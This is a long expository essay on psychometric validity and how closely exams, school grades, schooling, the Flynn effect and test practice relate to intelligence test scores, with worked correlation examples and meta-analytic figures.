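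The results can also change the definition of the construct. Suppose a psychologist builds an intelligence test from vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge, finding similarities, reaction time and two sensory tasks. Only the first four correlate with one another, so the psychologist decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle, explained in mime without words, turns out to share their common factor, and the definition has to change again. Cronbach and Meehl insisted on fresh data after each change, because otherwise a researcher could keep revising the theory to fit the results.

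When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. This makes it easy to defend a test by blaming the theory or the experiment, especially when the theory is as loose as theories of intelligence are. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a construct is vague when the network of laws relating it to other constructs and to observations is incomplete. They also doubted that a single number could express construct validity, though data can sometimes set limits on how much of the variation in scores reflects the construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires inventive solutions, then creativity's share has a tentative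 lower limit of .60², or 36%, and an upper limit of 84%.

### Agreement and difference

Two tests may agree only because they use the same method. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. The most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences every judgment about them.

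Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommended measuring at least two attributes by at least two methods, to separate the attribute's effect on scores from the method's. Measures of the same attribute should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different attributes do (discriminant validity). In the invented example below, reading and mathematics are each measured by an exam and by a teacher's rating. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

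| | Reading exam | Maths exam | Reading rating | Maths rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading exam | (.90) | | | |
| Maths exam | .45 | (.90) | | |
| Reading rating | .50 | .25 | (.80) | |
| Maths rating | .25 | .50 | .60 | (.80) |

Campbell and Fiske first look at the correlations between different measures of the same subject. Both are .50, which is high enough to take seriously. As required, they are higher than the correlations between measures that share neither subject nor method, which are only .25.

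The next comparison, which is harder to pass, requires a measure to correlate more with another measure of the same subject than with a different subject measured the same way. The exams pass narrowly, correlating .50 with the ratings in the same subjects and .45 with each other. The ratings fail, because a teacher's two ratings correlate .60 with each other and only .50 with the exams in the same subjects. These teachers seem to rate pupils partly on a general impression. With three or more subjects, Campbell and Fiske would also check that the correlations between subjects follow the same pattern under every method.

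In real data, measures of the same trait often correlated less with each other than with measures of other traits. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated .74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. One test of "social intelligence" had parts on remembering names and faces, on humour and on recognising mental states, which correlated only .23 to .31 with each other. The humour part correlated .48 with an ordinary comprehension test, and the mental-states part .47 with a vocabulary test. These results gave no support for a separate social intelligence.

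An intelligence test should correlate strongly with reasoning tests that use different materials, and less strongly with a test of school knowledge, even one in the same multiple-choice format. Theories of general ability predict positive correlations between almost all mental tests, so researchers need to specify in advance how high a correlation with school knowledge would be too high. If an intelligence test correlated as strongly with school exams as with other intelligence tests, there would be little reason to distinguish the two kinds of test.

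### Meaning, consequences and use

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, broadened the concept of validity further in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He describes it as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the way people interpret scores and the actions they take based on them. Among other things, he requires that the tasks should represent the whole construct, the scoring should fit the structure of the correlations, the results should hold for other tasks and groups, and the scores should relate to outside measures as expected. People should also solve the tasks in the way the theory assumes. If pupils fail a mathematics test mostly because they misread the questions, their low scores are not good evidence of weak mathematical ability.

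Messick also included the consequences of testing in validity, which has been more controversial. Suppose an intelligence test sends a child who has just moved to France into a special class because the child could not follow the instructions in French. The harm reveals a fault in the measurement, since the score reflected knowledge of French. If another child's score is accurate but the special class is badly taught, the school has read the score correctly but should change its policy. Critics object that including ethics and consequences makes it hard to say where validity is established, according to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026).

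Michael Kane, who built on Messick's approach, treats validation as building an argument for a stated use of a score. Suppose a school wants to put children with IQs above 130 into an advanced class. It first has to show that examiners score the answers correctly, and then that a child would get a similar result with other questions on another day. It also needs evidence that performance on the tasks reflects reasoning outside the test, and that the advanced class is a better place for high scorers.

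To justify reserving an advanced class for high scorers, a school needs evidence that they benefit from it more than other children would. Suppose high scorers would average 80 on a final exam after the advanced class and 75 after the ordinary one, while other children would average 65 and 60. The test predicts exam marks well in both classes, but both groups gain an average of five points from the advanced class, so on this evidence the scores are no reason to reserve it for high scorers.

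The American testing profession has largely adopted this emphasis on interpretation and use. Its *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for proposed uses. Shepard (2016) calls this a consensus definition and stresses that interpretation and use are parts of one idea. Evidence might therefore strongly support using an IQ score to predict grades but only weakly support interpreting the same score as a measure of inborn capacity.

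The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is the latest listed on *Testing Standards*, a page from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). A joint committee is revising it. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* lists a session on 10 April 2026 about revising the opening chapters, including the one on validity.

### An attribute that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that work on validity had drifted away from measurement. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can be evidence that both conditions hold, but they do not make a test valid.

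The height of the mercury in a thermometer depended on temperature long before physicists could explain heat, so the thermometer was valid by Borsboom and colleagues' definition before anyone could have made a good case for its validity. A test might also predict many things without measuring the attribute it is named after.

Whether an IQ test can measure general ability, or g, depends on what explains the general factor. If Spearman was right that one general ability lies behind all the scores, an IQ test can be a valid measure of it. On the sampling and mutualism theories, no single general ability causes the scores, so an IQ would not measure g the way a thermometer measures temperature. Researchers have not settled which explanation is correct, so nobody has yet shown that IQ tests meet the two conditions for g.

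Borsboom also objects that a network of relations rarely picks out one psychological attribute. A network that links intelligence only to doing well at school, at work and on puzzles could describe persistence almost as well. Freiesleben, who writes about validating tests of AI models, replies that richer networks might solve this problem, and prefers them because they do not require proof that the attribute exists. Other writers consider the accounts complementary.

 

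Networks tell researchers what evidence to collect, and Kane's arguments tell a school whether it has enough for a particular decision.

### The charge of circularity

The best-known evidence for intelligence tests is that their scores correlate with school performance. Richardson and Norgate argue that this proves little, because test makers chose questions partly for their agreement with school results or with older tests. In their view, intelligence tests and school achievement tests are "merely different versions of the same test". School results also affect which occupations people can enter, so a correlation between IQ and occupational level may partly reflect the correlation between IQ and schooling.

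A correlation with school performance cannot by itself show that a test measures intelligence. But choosing questions because they correlate with grades cannot create a lasting correlation out of nothing. Suppose a test maker gives 50 children 100 questions that are unrelated to school performance, then keeps the ten that correlate best with their grades. The total on those ten questions will correlate about .6 with grades among the same 50 children, by luck. Among the next 50 children, the expected correlation is zero. If a test keeps predicting grades in new groups, it must be measuring something that matters at school, though that could be reasoning, earlier learning or familiarity with tests.

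Richardson and Norgate add that IQ and school achievement correlate more strongly as children get older, and that parents who encourage school learning raise their children's IQs. Both findings fit their view that IQ tests measure school-like learning. But the correlation could also grow because children who reason well learn more from each year of school, and parents' encouragement could improve reasoning itself.

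Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that a test can become more trusted than the judgments first used to check it. They gave the thermometer as an example. People first judged temperature by touch, and a thermometer had to agree roughly with touch to be believed. It then proved more consistent, giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, so people came to trust it more. Binet's test likewise had to agree with teachers at first. But by 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would look for something that was holding the child back or misleading the teachers.

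The comparison shows that a measure can stop depending on the criterion used to build it. Showing that intelligence tests have done so requires evidence that wasn't used to choose their questions. Some of this evidence comes from experiments showing that matrix puzzles depend on executive attention, which no school subject teaches. Reaction times are also useful because schools don't teach or grade them. They correlate with IQ, but Richardson and Norgate point out that the correlations are small and that anxiety, motivation and video-game practice can affect reaction times.

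Job performance is another outside check on intelligence tests. Hundreds of studies before the 1970s found observed correlations of about .2 to .3 between the two, so someone above average on the test had a 56% to 60% chance of being above average at the job. Most of the studies relied on supervisors' ratings, which have their own problems. Brain research has helped less. A review that Richardson and Norgate quote found that different reasoning tasks activate different brain regions, and it found no sign of a single reasoning system.

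This evidence is enough to reject the strongest criticism, that intelligence tests measure only what schools reward. It is much weaker evidence that the tests measure one general ability, because attention, speed and several separate skills could produce the same modest correlations.

### Why proxies do not chain

Exams may predict success, but this does not follow from exams correlating with ability and ability correlating with success. People often combine correlations in this way to fill gaps in the evidence.

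Suppose an exam correlates .7 with ability, and ability correlates .5 with some later outcome. Split the exam score into the part that ability predicts and a leftover part, which might reflect revision or good teaching. Split the outcome in the same way. The parts that ability predicts contribute .7 × .5, or .35, to the correlation between exam and outcome. The leftovers can add to that or subtract from it, depending on how they are related:

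exam–outcome r = .7 × .5 + leftover r × √(1 − .7²) × √(1 − .5²)

The product of the two square roots is .62. If the leftovers are unrelated, the exam correlates .35 with the outcome. If hard work raises both, so that the leftovers correlate .5, that correlation rises to .66. Since the leftover correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, the exam's correlation with the outcome can range from −.27 to .97.

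A better proxy narrows the range, but slowly. In each row below, ability still correlates .5 with the outcome.

| Exam's correlation with ability | Lowest possible correlation with the outcome | If the leftovers are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | −.27 | .35 | .97 |
| .90 | .07 | .45 | .83 |
| .95 | .20 | .48 | .75 |
| .99 | .37 | .50 | .62 |

The extremes are unlikely in practice because they require the leftovers to match perfectly. But even a moderate link between the leftovers changes the answer a lot, and the two original correlations give no information about that link. Cronbach and Meehl made the same objection to a proposal to credit a new test with an older test's predictive record. They allowed this only if the two tests correlated so highly that neither had any appreciable reliable variation of its own. An exam that correlates .7 with ability falls far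 short of that standard, so a researcher who wants to know how well it predicts income has to compare exam results with income directly.

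## How closely do exams and grades track intelligence test scores?

The .7 correlation between the exam and ability in that example was made up but realistic. Pupils' scores on intelligence tests and standardised achievement tests usually correlate between the mid-.60s and the mid-.70s, according to Kaufman, Reynolds and colleagues (2012), in *Are cognitive g and academic achievement g one and the same g?* Teachers' grades track intelligence test scores less closely, with an average correlation of about .44. Some researchers report figures as high as .94, but those are correlations between factors estimated from many tests, not between the scores pupils receive.

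### National exams in England

In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children from age 11, when they took the Cognitive Abilities Test, to age 16, when they took GCSEs in 25 subjects. The test has verbal, numerical and non-verbal parts. The researchers estimated one general factor from the test and another from the GCSEs. Thompson (2013) explains in *IQ and GCSE results in England r=0.81* that the GCSE factor was based on the most commonly taken subjects. The two factors correlated at .81.

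Pupils' actual results also reflect measurement error and anything specific to one paper, such as drawing skill in an art exam, which the factors leave out. Suppose IQ correlates .95 with the ability factor and average exam marks correlate .90 with the exam factor. If IQ and exam marks are connected only through these factors, which correlate .81 with each other, they will correlate .81 × .95 × .90, or .69.

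Deary and colleagues also reported results for single subjects, which are closer to the grades a school sees. General ability at 11 accounted for 58.6% of the variation in mathematics results at 16, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. The square roots of these shares give correlations of .77, .69 and .43. A child above average in general ability at 11 therefore had about a 78% chance of being above average in mathematics at 16, and about a 64% chance in art and design.

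Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts educational achievement pretty well* (2019) summarizes how many children in the study gained five GCSEs at grades A* to C, an important threshold at the time. Of children with average g at age 11, 58% reached it, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average (equivalent to an IQ of 115) and 16% of those one standard deviation below. By a rough calculation, these percentages imply a correlation of about .75 between g and exam performance five years later.

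Revising for GCSEs cannot have raised scores on a test the children took at 11, though good schooling or a supportive home could have raised both their test scores and their GCSE results. GCSE results also depended on something the intelligence test did not measure. Girls had no advantage in g, yet 61% of them reached the threshold, compared with 50% of boys, and they did better in every subject except physics. Their better verbal ability did not explain the difference.

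### American admission tests

In *Scholastic Assessment or g?* (2004), Frey and Detterman found that SAT scores correlated .82 with a general factor from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of ten tests that the US military uses to select recruits. They were checking the College Board's long-held position that the SAT measured reasoning and not intelligence. Their data came from an American survey that began in 1979, in which nearly 12,000 young people had taken the military tests and 917 of them also had SAT scores. In *ACT and general cognitive ability* (2008), Koenig, Frey and Detterman repeated the analysis for 1,075 people who had taken the ACT and found a correlation of .77.

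Frey and Detterman also derived a formula for converting an SAT score into an IQ. A score of 1000 on the SAT of that time converts to an IQ of about 119. The errors have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so roughly a third of students would have an IQ more than 6 points away from the formula's estimate.

The meaning of the .82 correlation depends on what the military tests measure. *What grades and achievement tests measure* (Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2016) uses a score from the same battery, the Armed Forces Qualification Test, as a measure of achievement, but lists 50 papers that use it as a measure of intelligence. In the 1979 survey, that score correlated about .70 with IQ scores from school records. Frey and Detterman concede that the battery may mainly measure what people have learned. If so, part of the .82 correlation is agreement between two tests of learning.

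Frey and Detterman's second study avoided this problem. It compared the SAT scores of 103 undergraduates with their scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns with no school content. The correlation was .48. The students attended a selective university, where SAT scores had a standard deviation of 119, compared with 226 in the survey. Correcting for this range restriction (u = 226/119, or 1.9) gives the reported correlation of .72. Using 200, the standard deviation for which the College Board designed the scale, would have given .68. The SAT's ability to predict the matrix scores came almost entirely from its mathematics half.

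Frey (2019), in *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, reports that later studies put the correlation between the SAT and intelligence at roughly .5 to .9, depending on the students and on how intelligence was defined. Frey adds that the SAT correlated as highly with traditional intelligence tests as those tests did with each other. The old SAT is therefore hard to tell apart from an intelligence test by Campbell and Fiske's standard of discriminant validity. Frey also accepts that test anxiety and self-confidence have some influence on scores. However, the .82 correlation is for the SAT of the 1970s, and today's version is closer to a school exam.

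### Are ability and achievement the same thing?

The general factor in achievement tests is closely related to g, the general factor in intelligence tests, but distinct from it. Kaufman and colleagues compared these factors in two large American samples, one of 2,520 people aged 4 to 19 and one of 4,969 aged 5 to 19. Each person took intelligence tests and tests of reading, writing and mathematics individually with an examiner. The two factors correlated .83 on average, so they share about 69% of their variation (.83²). The correlation was lowest at ages four and five (.77) and highest at ages seven to nine (.94), both in the same sample. Models that treated the factors as identical, by fixing their correlation at 1, fitted worse at every age.

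Some of that agreement comes from overlapping content. The best single measure of g was a general knowledge quiz in one of the two sets of intelligence tests and a set of verbal riddles in the other. Kaufman and colleagues also moved listening comprehension and oral expression from the achievement tests to the ability tests because the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model counts them as crystallised intelligence, though another researcher could reasonably have kept them as achievement tests.

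But overlapping content cannot be the whole explanation. Fluid reasoning was the broad ability most strongly connected with the ability factor, with average loadings of 1.0 and .95, and schools do not teach the abstract pattern puzzles used to test it. The achievement tests therefore shared much more with the ability factor than vocabulary and general knowledge.

### Teachers' grades

The largest body of evidence on grades is a meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues (2015), which pooled results from 240 samples with 105,185 participants. Intelligence tests correlated .44 with school grades on average. Correcting for measurement error and for range restriction on the intelligence tests raised the figure to .54. With a correlation of .44, a pupil who is above average on one measure has about a 65% chance of being above average on the other, compared with about 68% at .54.

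| School grades | Observed correlation with intelligence | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | .44 | .54 |
| Mathematics and science | .42 | .49 |
| Languages | .36 | .44 |
| Elementary school | .40 | .45 |
| Middle and high school | .46 | .54–.58 |

The correlation may be lower in elementary school because the material is easier, so children who reason less well can make up for it with practice. Earlier researchers had reported higher correlations in elementary school than in later schooling. They attributed the later drop partly to weaker pupils leaving school, which narrowed the range of ability among those who remained.

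A second meta-analysis, *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018), combined 74 studies of 80,145 pupils and also found an average correlation of .44, this time for grades and achievement tests together. Kriegbaum (2019) reports in *The Relative Importance of Motivation in the School Context* that this correlation did not depend on grade level. The correlation was higher for tests of general intelligence than for purely nonverbal ones, as one would expect if verbal questions have more in common with schoolwork.

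Individual samples vary widely around the averages. Among the samples from Roth and colleagues that the statistics package psychmeta includes, scores on a verbal test correlated only .07 with grades in one group of twelfth-graders, while the correlation was .61 in a group of 25 Indian students. The second group is so small that its true correlation could easily lie anywhere from about .3 to .8. An average also depends on what researchers count as intelligence. In *Types of Intelligence and Academic Performance*, Lozano-Blasco, Quílez-Robres and colleagues (2022) found an average correlation of .37 across 27 studies, but they included emotional intelligence and pupils' beliefs about their own intelligence.

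Grades track intelligence less closely than exams do, even after random measurement error is removed from both the grades and the intelligence scores. Kaufman and colleagues cite two studies that estimated a general factor from grades, as Deary and colleagues did from GCSEs. In one, which covered 17 school subjects, ability explained 40% of the variation in the grade factor, equivalent to a correlation of .63. The other, in Germany, also found .63. Both correlations are well below the .81 to .83 for exams and achievement tests.

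Kriegbaum's results seem to contradict this, since intelligence correlated about equally with grades and with standardised tests across the 74 studies. But those studies used different pupils and different intelligence tests, which could hide a real difference. Borghans and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared the two measures among the same people. In all three groups, IQ correlated more strongly with achievement tests than with grades: .70 and .46 in the American survey, .51 and .34 in a study of British children born in 1970, and .38 and .11 at a Dutch secondary school.

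### What else goes into a grade

Hard work is the obvious candidate for explaining differences in grades that intelligence doesn't. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires on conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, careful and persistent. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* (Cucina, Byle and Burtnick, 2025) reports results from a 2016 study by Cucina and colleagues, in which high school GPA correlated .32 to .40 with g and .32 with conscientiousness. If the two traits were unrelated, they would together account for about a quarter of the variation in grades, using the higher figure for g (.40² + .32² = .26).

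Cucina and colleagues cite a study of 3,775 German pupils in their last year of school, in which intelligence and conscientiousness each predicted grades. A given increase in one predicted about the same improvement in grades whatever the level of the other. The study therefore did not support the old theory it tested, that performance is motivation multiplied by ability, which would mean that diligence helps able pupils more than others.

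The cleanest comparison comes from the Dutch school, where conscientiousness correlated .20 with pupils' grades and −.01 with their achievement test scores. Grit, a measure of perseverance, correlated .24 with grades and −.01 with the test. Matrix puzzle scores correlated more strongly with the test (.38) than with grades (.11). Range restriction probably lowered all these correlations, because the sample of about 350 came from the top two of the school's three tracks. Still, diligence seems to have improved these pupils' grades but not their test scores.

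Motivation matters too, though less than intelligence. In the meta-analysis by Kriegbaum and colleagues, it correlated .27 with school achievement. Intelligence and motivation together explained 24% of the variation in achievement. Intelligence alone accounted for about 16 percentage points of this, motivation alone for 4, and the overlap between them for the rest. Pupils' expectations of doing well were more closely related to achievement than how much they valued the subject. Part of that link could reflect the effect of achievement on expectations, since pupils who get good marks will come to expect them.

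Antisocial behaviour may lower grades less than disorganisation does. Among the British children, teachers' ratings of disorganised behaviour at age ten correlated −.36 with grades at 16, and ratings of antisocial behaviour correlated −.17. Once Borghans and colleagues took the other personality measures into account, antisocial behaviour no longer predicted grades.

Grades may also depend on teachers' opinions of their pupils. In one of the studies in Kriegbaum's thesis, 27 teachers judged the mathematical aptitude of 519 elementary school children at four points over about a year. Children whom teachers judged more able went on to get higher mathematics grades than their earlier grades predicted. Children who were confident in mathematics also received higher aptitude judgments later. The correlations cannot show whether the teachers noticed real ability that earlier grades had missed or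 marked according to their expectations.

Differences in standards between schools weaken the link further. If two equally large schools have pupils with average IQs of 90 and 110 but give the same distribution of grades, a pupil with an IQ of 110 is average at one school and near the top at the other. If IQ and grades correlate .50 within each school, and IQs across both schools have the usual standard deviation of 15, the correlation across all the pupils falls to .37 because of the difference in standards alone.

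### Do achievement tests measure personality as well?

Borghans and colleagues go further and argue that achievement tests, like grades, partly measure personality. They compared how much variation IQ and personality each explained with how much they explained together. In Britain, for example, the two together explained 22% of the variation in grades and personality alone explained 19%, so IQ added only 3 percentage points. The same subtraction gives the other figures below.

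| | IQ only | Personality only | Shared by both | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British mathematics test, age 10 | 18% | 11% | 23% | 48% |
| British grades, age 16 | 3% | 11% | 8% | 78% |
| US Armed Forces Qualification Test | 37% | 5% | 12% | 46% |
| US grades, ninth grade | 16% | 3% | 6% | 75% |

In both countries, IQ explains much more of the variation in test scores than in grades. The two countries' results differ on whether personality matters more than IQ, probably in large part because the studies used different measures. The British study had a single matrices test for IQ but six personality scales, at least three of them from teachers. The American survey had full IQ scores from school records but only two short personality questionnaires, one on self-esteem and one on whether people feel in control of their lives.

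A weak IQ measure can make personality look important when it is not. Suppose exam marks depend only on ability and luck, and correlate .80 with ability. Suppose also that a short IQ test correlates .70 with ability, and that a teacher's rating of how organised a child is correlates .50 with it, because teachers tend to see able children as organised. The IQ test alone will explain 31% of the variation in marks. Adding the rating raises this to 36%, even though being organised has no effect on marks, because the rating reflects some of the ability that the IQ test missed. Something similar may have happened in Britain, where IQ correlated −.40 with teachers' ratings of disorganised behaviour.

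The factor studies are less open to this problem because they estimate ability from many tests. Their results are also consistent with Borghans and colleagues being partly right. A correlation of .81 to .83 leaves about a third of the variation in the exam factor unexplained by ability, which is easily large enough to include the 5% to 11% that personality explains by itself in the achievement tests above. Effort may also affect intelligence tests. Borghans and colleagues cite an experiment in which less conscientious men did better on an IQ test when they were paid for it. If the same pupils try hard on both kinds of test, their effort will make ability and achievement look more alike than they are.

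The evidence that personality matters for grades is strong, since it comes from several data sets and involves traits that barely correlate with IQ. The evidence is weaker for achievement tests, where personality probably contributes something but ability contributes far more.

### How often would a pupil land in the wrong half?

If a school uses only exam marks or grades to judge which pupils are in the top half for ability, its chance of putting a pupil in the wrong half is 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between marks and ability and both are normally distributed. The chance is smaller for pupils whose marks are well above or below average, as the last two columns show.

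| Measure used to judge ability | r | Wrong half, all pupils | Wrong half, pupils 1 standard deviation above average | Wrong half, pupils 2 standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, observed | .44 | 35% | 31% | 16% |
| Grades, corrected | .54 | 32% | 26% | 10% |
| Standardised exam, typical observed | .70 | 25% | 16% | 2.5% |
| General exam factor | .81 | 20% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Second version of the same IQ test | .90 | 14% | 2% | under 0.1% |

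In a typical class of 30, exam marks would put seven or eight pupils in a different half of the class from their IQ scores, and grades would misplace ten or eleven. By comparison, a second IQ test would put about four pupils in a different half from the first, and tossing a coin would misplace 15. A real school can't achieve the 20% figure for the exam factor because it has only the marks on the certificate.

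Most of the pupils placed in the wrong half are near the middle, where a few marks can change which half they fall in. A pupil whose exam marks are two standard deviations above average is very unlikely to be below average in ability. A pupil whose grades are that far above average still has about a one in six chance of being below average in ability.

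## Can a score rise without the ability rising?

When a score goes up, the ability behind it may not have changed. If a girl has an IQ of 100 at age 11 and 106 at age 12, she may reason better relative to other children. She may also have learned some of the words in the vocabulary section, remembered how the puzzles work or tried harder. The same uncertainty applies to whole countries, where average test scores and grades have risen for decades.

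### What a year of school adds

Children with higher IQs tend to stay in education longer, so a link between schooling and IQ does not show that schooling raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from studies of about 616,000 people. The studies used three research designs to try to separate the effect of schooling on IQ from the effect of IQ on schooling.

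In the simplest design, researchers compare people who had the same test score in childhood but spent different lengths of time in education. If those who stayed longer score higher in middle age, schooling may be the reason. But childhood scores contain measurement error, so people with the same score do not all have the same ability. Suppose education has no effect on ability but correlates .5 with it, years of education have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the childhood test has a reliability of .80. Education will still seem to add about 0.75 IQ points a year, because among children with the same score, those who later stayed on were slightly abler to begin with. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection and finds a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for reliability.

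A change in the law gives a cleaner comparison, because pupils do not choose it. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with municipalities making the change at different times. Researchers compared the IQ scores of young men from different areas when they entered military service, and estimated that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points. Such estimates have to allow for pupils who would have stayed on anyway. If a reform adds half a year to the average pupil's schooling and raises the average IQ by one point, the implied effect is two points per year.

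The remaining design compares children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school. Two children born a day apart can be practically the same age but differ by a year of schooling. Researchers plot scores against age within each grade, extend the lines to the cutoff and measure the gap between them. In a study of over 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

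| Design | IQ points per extra year of education | After allowing for publication bias | Average age at the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same childhood score | 1.2 | 1.1 | 63 |
| Change in the law | 2.1 | 1.4 | 48 |
| School-entry cutoff | 5.2 | 4.2 | 10 |

The cutoff studies give the largest effect partly because of the tests they used. Nearly half were tests of taught material such as reading and arithmetic, where scores rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found no cutoff study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

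Studies of legal changes are the best guide to lasting effects, and they suggest a gain of one or two points per year of school. But that estimate applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left school early. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that extra years may add less for people who already have a degree, perhaps because they would otherwise be doing mentally demanding jobs. Nobody has properly tested whether the gains add up from year to year, so it would be wrong to multiply two points by twelve years of school.

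### General ability or particular skills?

An IQ is based on the total score across several tests, so it can rise when only a few skills have improved. If schooling raised general ability (g), scores on every test should rise in proportion to the test's loading on g. Scores on a vocabulary test with a loading of .8 should rise twice as much, in standard deviations, as scores on a digit test with a loading of .4.

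Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, examined whether education improves general ability, or g, or only particular skills. They studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at about age 11. At about 70, they took the same test and nine others. After adjusting for the childhood score, people with more years of education did better on seven of the ten tests, and the link was strongest for remembering a story. Education had no reliable direct link with the other three, which tested holding a sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards. A model in which education affected only particular skills fitted the scores better than one in which it worked through g. However, both models fitted well and the comparison relies on a single childhood test, so this is fairly weak evidence against an effect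 on g.

Other studies disagree about which skills improve. *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (2012) used the nearly random dates on which 18-year-old Swedes took the army's tests. Ten extra days of school raised scores on tests of acquired knowledge by about 1% of a standard deviation, but did not raise fluid reasoning scores. At that rate, a 180-day school year would raise knowledge scores by just under three IQ points. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) applied the cutoff design to 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found gains in fluid reasoning and working memory as well as knowledge. The legal changes that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob reviewed also raised fluid reasoning, by about 2.3 points for each extra year of school.

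Schooling probably improves more than knowledge, at least in younger children. But broad gains don't necessarily mean that general ability (g) has risen, since school could improve several abilities separately.

### Higher scores in each generation

In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or roughly three points a decade. He later reported gains in many other countries, and psychologists named the trend the Flynn effect. Test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which makes the trend easy to miss, but Flynn found it by comparing people's scores on old and new versions. The average American of 1932 would have had an IQ of about 86 by 1978 standards, which is hard to believe if IQ measures intelligence directly.

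The trend has reversed in some countries. Scores rose among Norwegian conscripts born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that the fall also appears between older and younger brothers, so a change in which families have children cannot explain it.

To interpret such trends, researchers need to know whether a score means the same thing in each generation. This condition, called measurement invariance, holds if people with the same ability have the same expected score whatever group they belong to. Binet's question about how a fly differs from a butterfly could easily violate it. If 80% of country children at a given level of reasoning answer correctly, but only 50% of city children at the same level do because fewer of them have seen a butterfly, the question is biased against city children.

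A difference in average scores does not by itself show that a test is biased. Suppose 80% of strong reasoners and 40% of weak reasoners solve an arithmetic problem, whichever of two schools they attend. If three-quarters of the pupils at one school are strong reasoners and a quarter at the other, 70% will solve it at the first school and 50% at the second. Equally able pupils are equally likely to solve the problem at either school, so the gap comes from the difference in reasoning. Whether an admission test predicts college grades equally well for different groups is a separate question.

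To check for bias between two groups, researchers match people from each group on the rest of the test and compare their answers to a given question, or fit one factor model to both groups and check that each subtest relates to the factors in the same way. Both methods can miss bias. For example, if every question disadvantages city children equally, matching them with other children on the remaining questions will hide the bias.

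In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues made such checks on five sets of scores from different generations. Invariance failed, so a rise in the abilities the tests measure could not fully explain the gains. One of Flynn's examples shows how scores can rise for another reason. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the expected answer is that both are mammals. People who have learned to sort things into scientific categories will score higher on such questions, even if they are no better at solving unfamiliar problems.

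Some recent declines look more like real changes in ability. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found falling scores on a test of reasoning with figures that did meet the condition of measurement invariance across cohorts. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*. The paper suggests, as speculation, that people have become more specialised. The samples were also quite small, with 630 people in 2005 and 286 in 2018, and differed in their mix of educational levels.

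### Practice and coaching

People usually do better the second time they take a test. In two experiments in *Is trying harder enough?*, adults took a ten-question test that involved imagining folded paper, then a second version designed to be equally hard. Their average scores rose from 4.79 to 5.21 in one experiment and from 4.49 to 4.93 in the other, gains equivalent to nearly three IQ points. Spatial ability doesn't improve that much in a few minutes, so the likely cause is familiarity with the test, unless the second version was slightly easier. A 2007 meta-analysis by John Hausknecht and colleagues found that people gained an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or four IQ points, when they retook tests of mental ability. They gained more if they saw the same questions again or received coaching.

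A gain of four points matters most near a cutoff. If an advanced class admits only children with IQs above 130, about 2.3% of children qualify. Among children who all gained four points from practice, about 4.2% qualify.

Companies that sell SAT preparation have advertised gains of 100 points or more. Many of their customers improve, but so do students who retake the test without coaching. Derek Briggs, who reviewed the research for an association of admission counsellors in 2009, put the average gain from coaching at about 30 points on the 1600-point scale. The standard deviation is around 200, so this is equivalent to about two IQ points. Part of the gain may be real learning, since the SAT now covers school mathematics, and a student who learns to solve quadratic equations for the test can still solve them afterwards. But learning only when to guess raises a student's score without improving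 their mathematics.

### Trying harder

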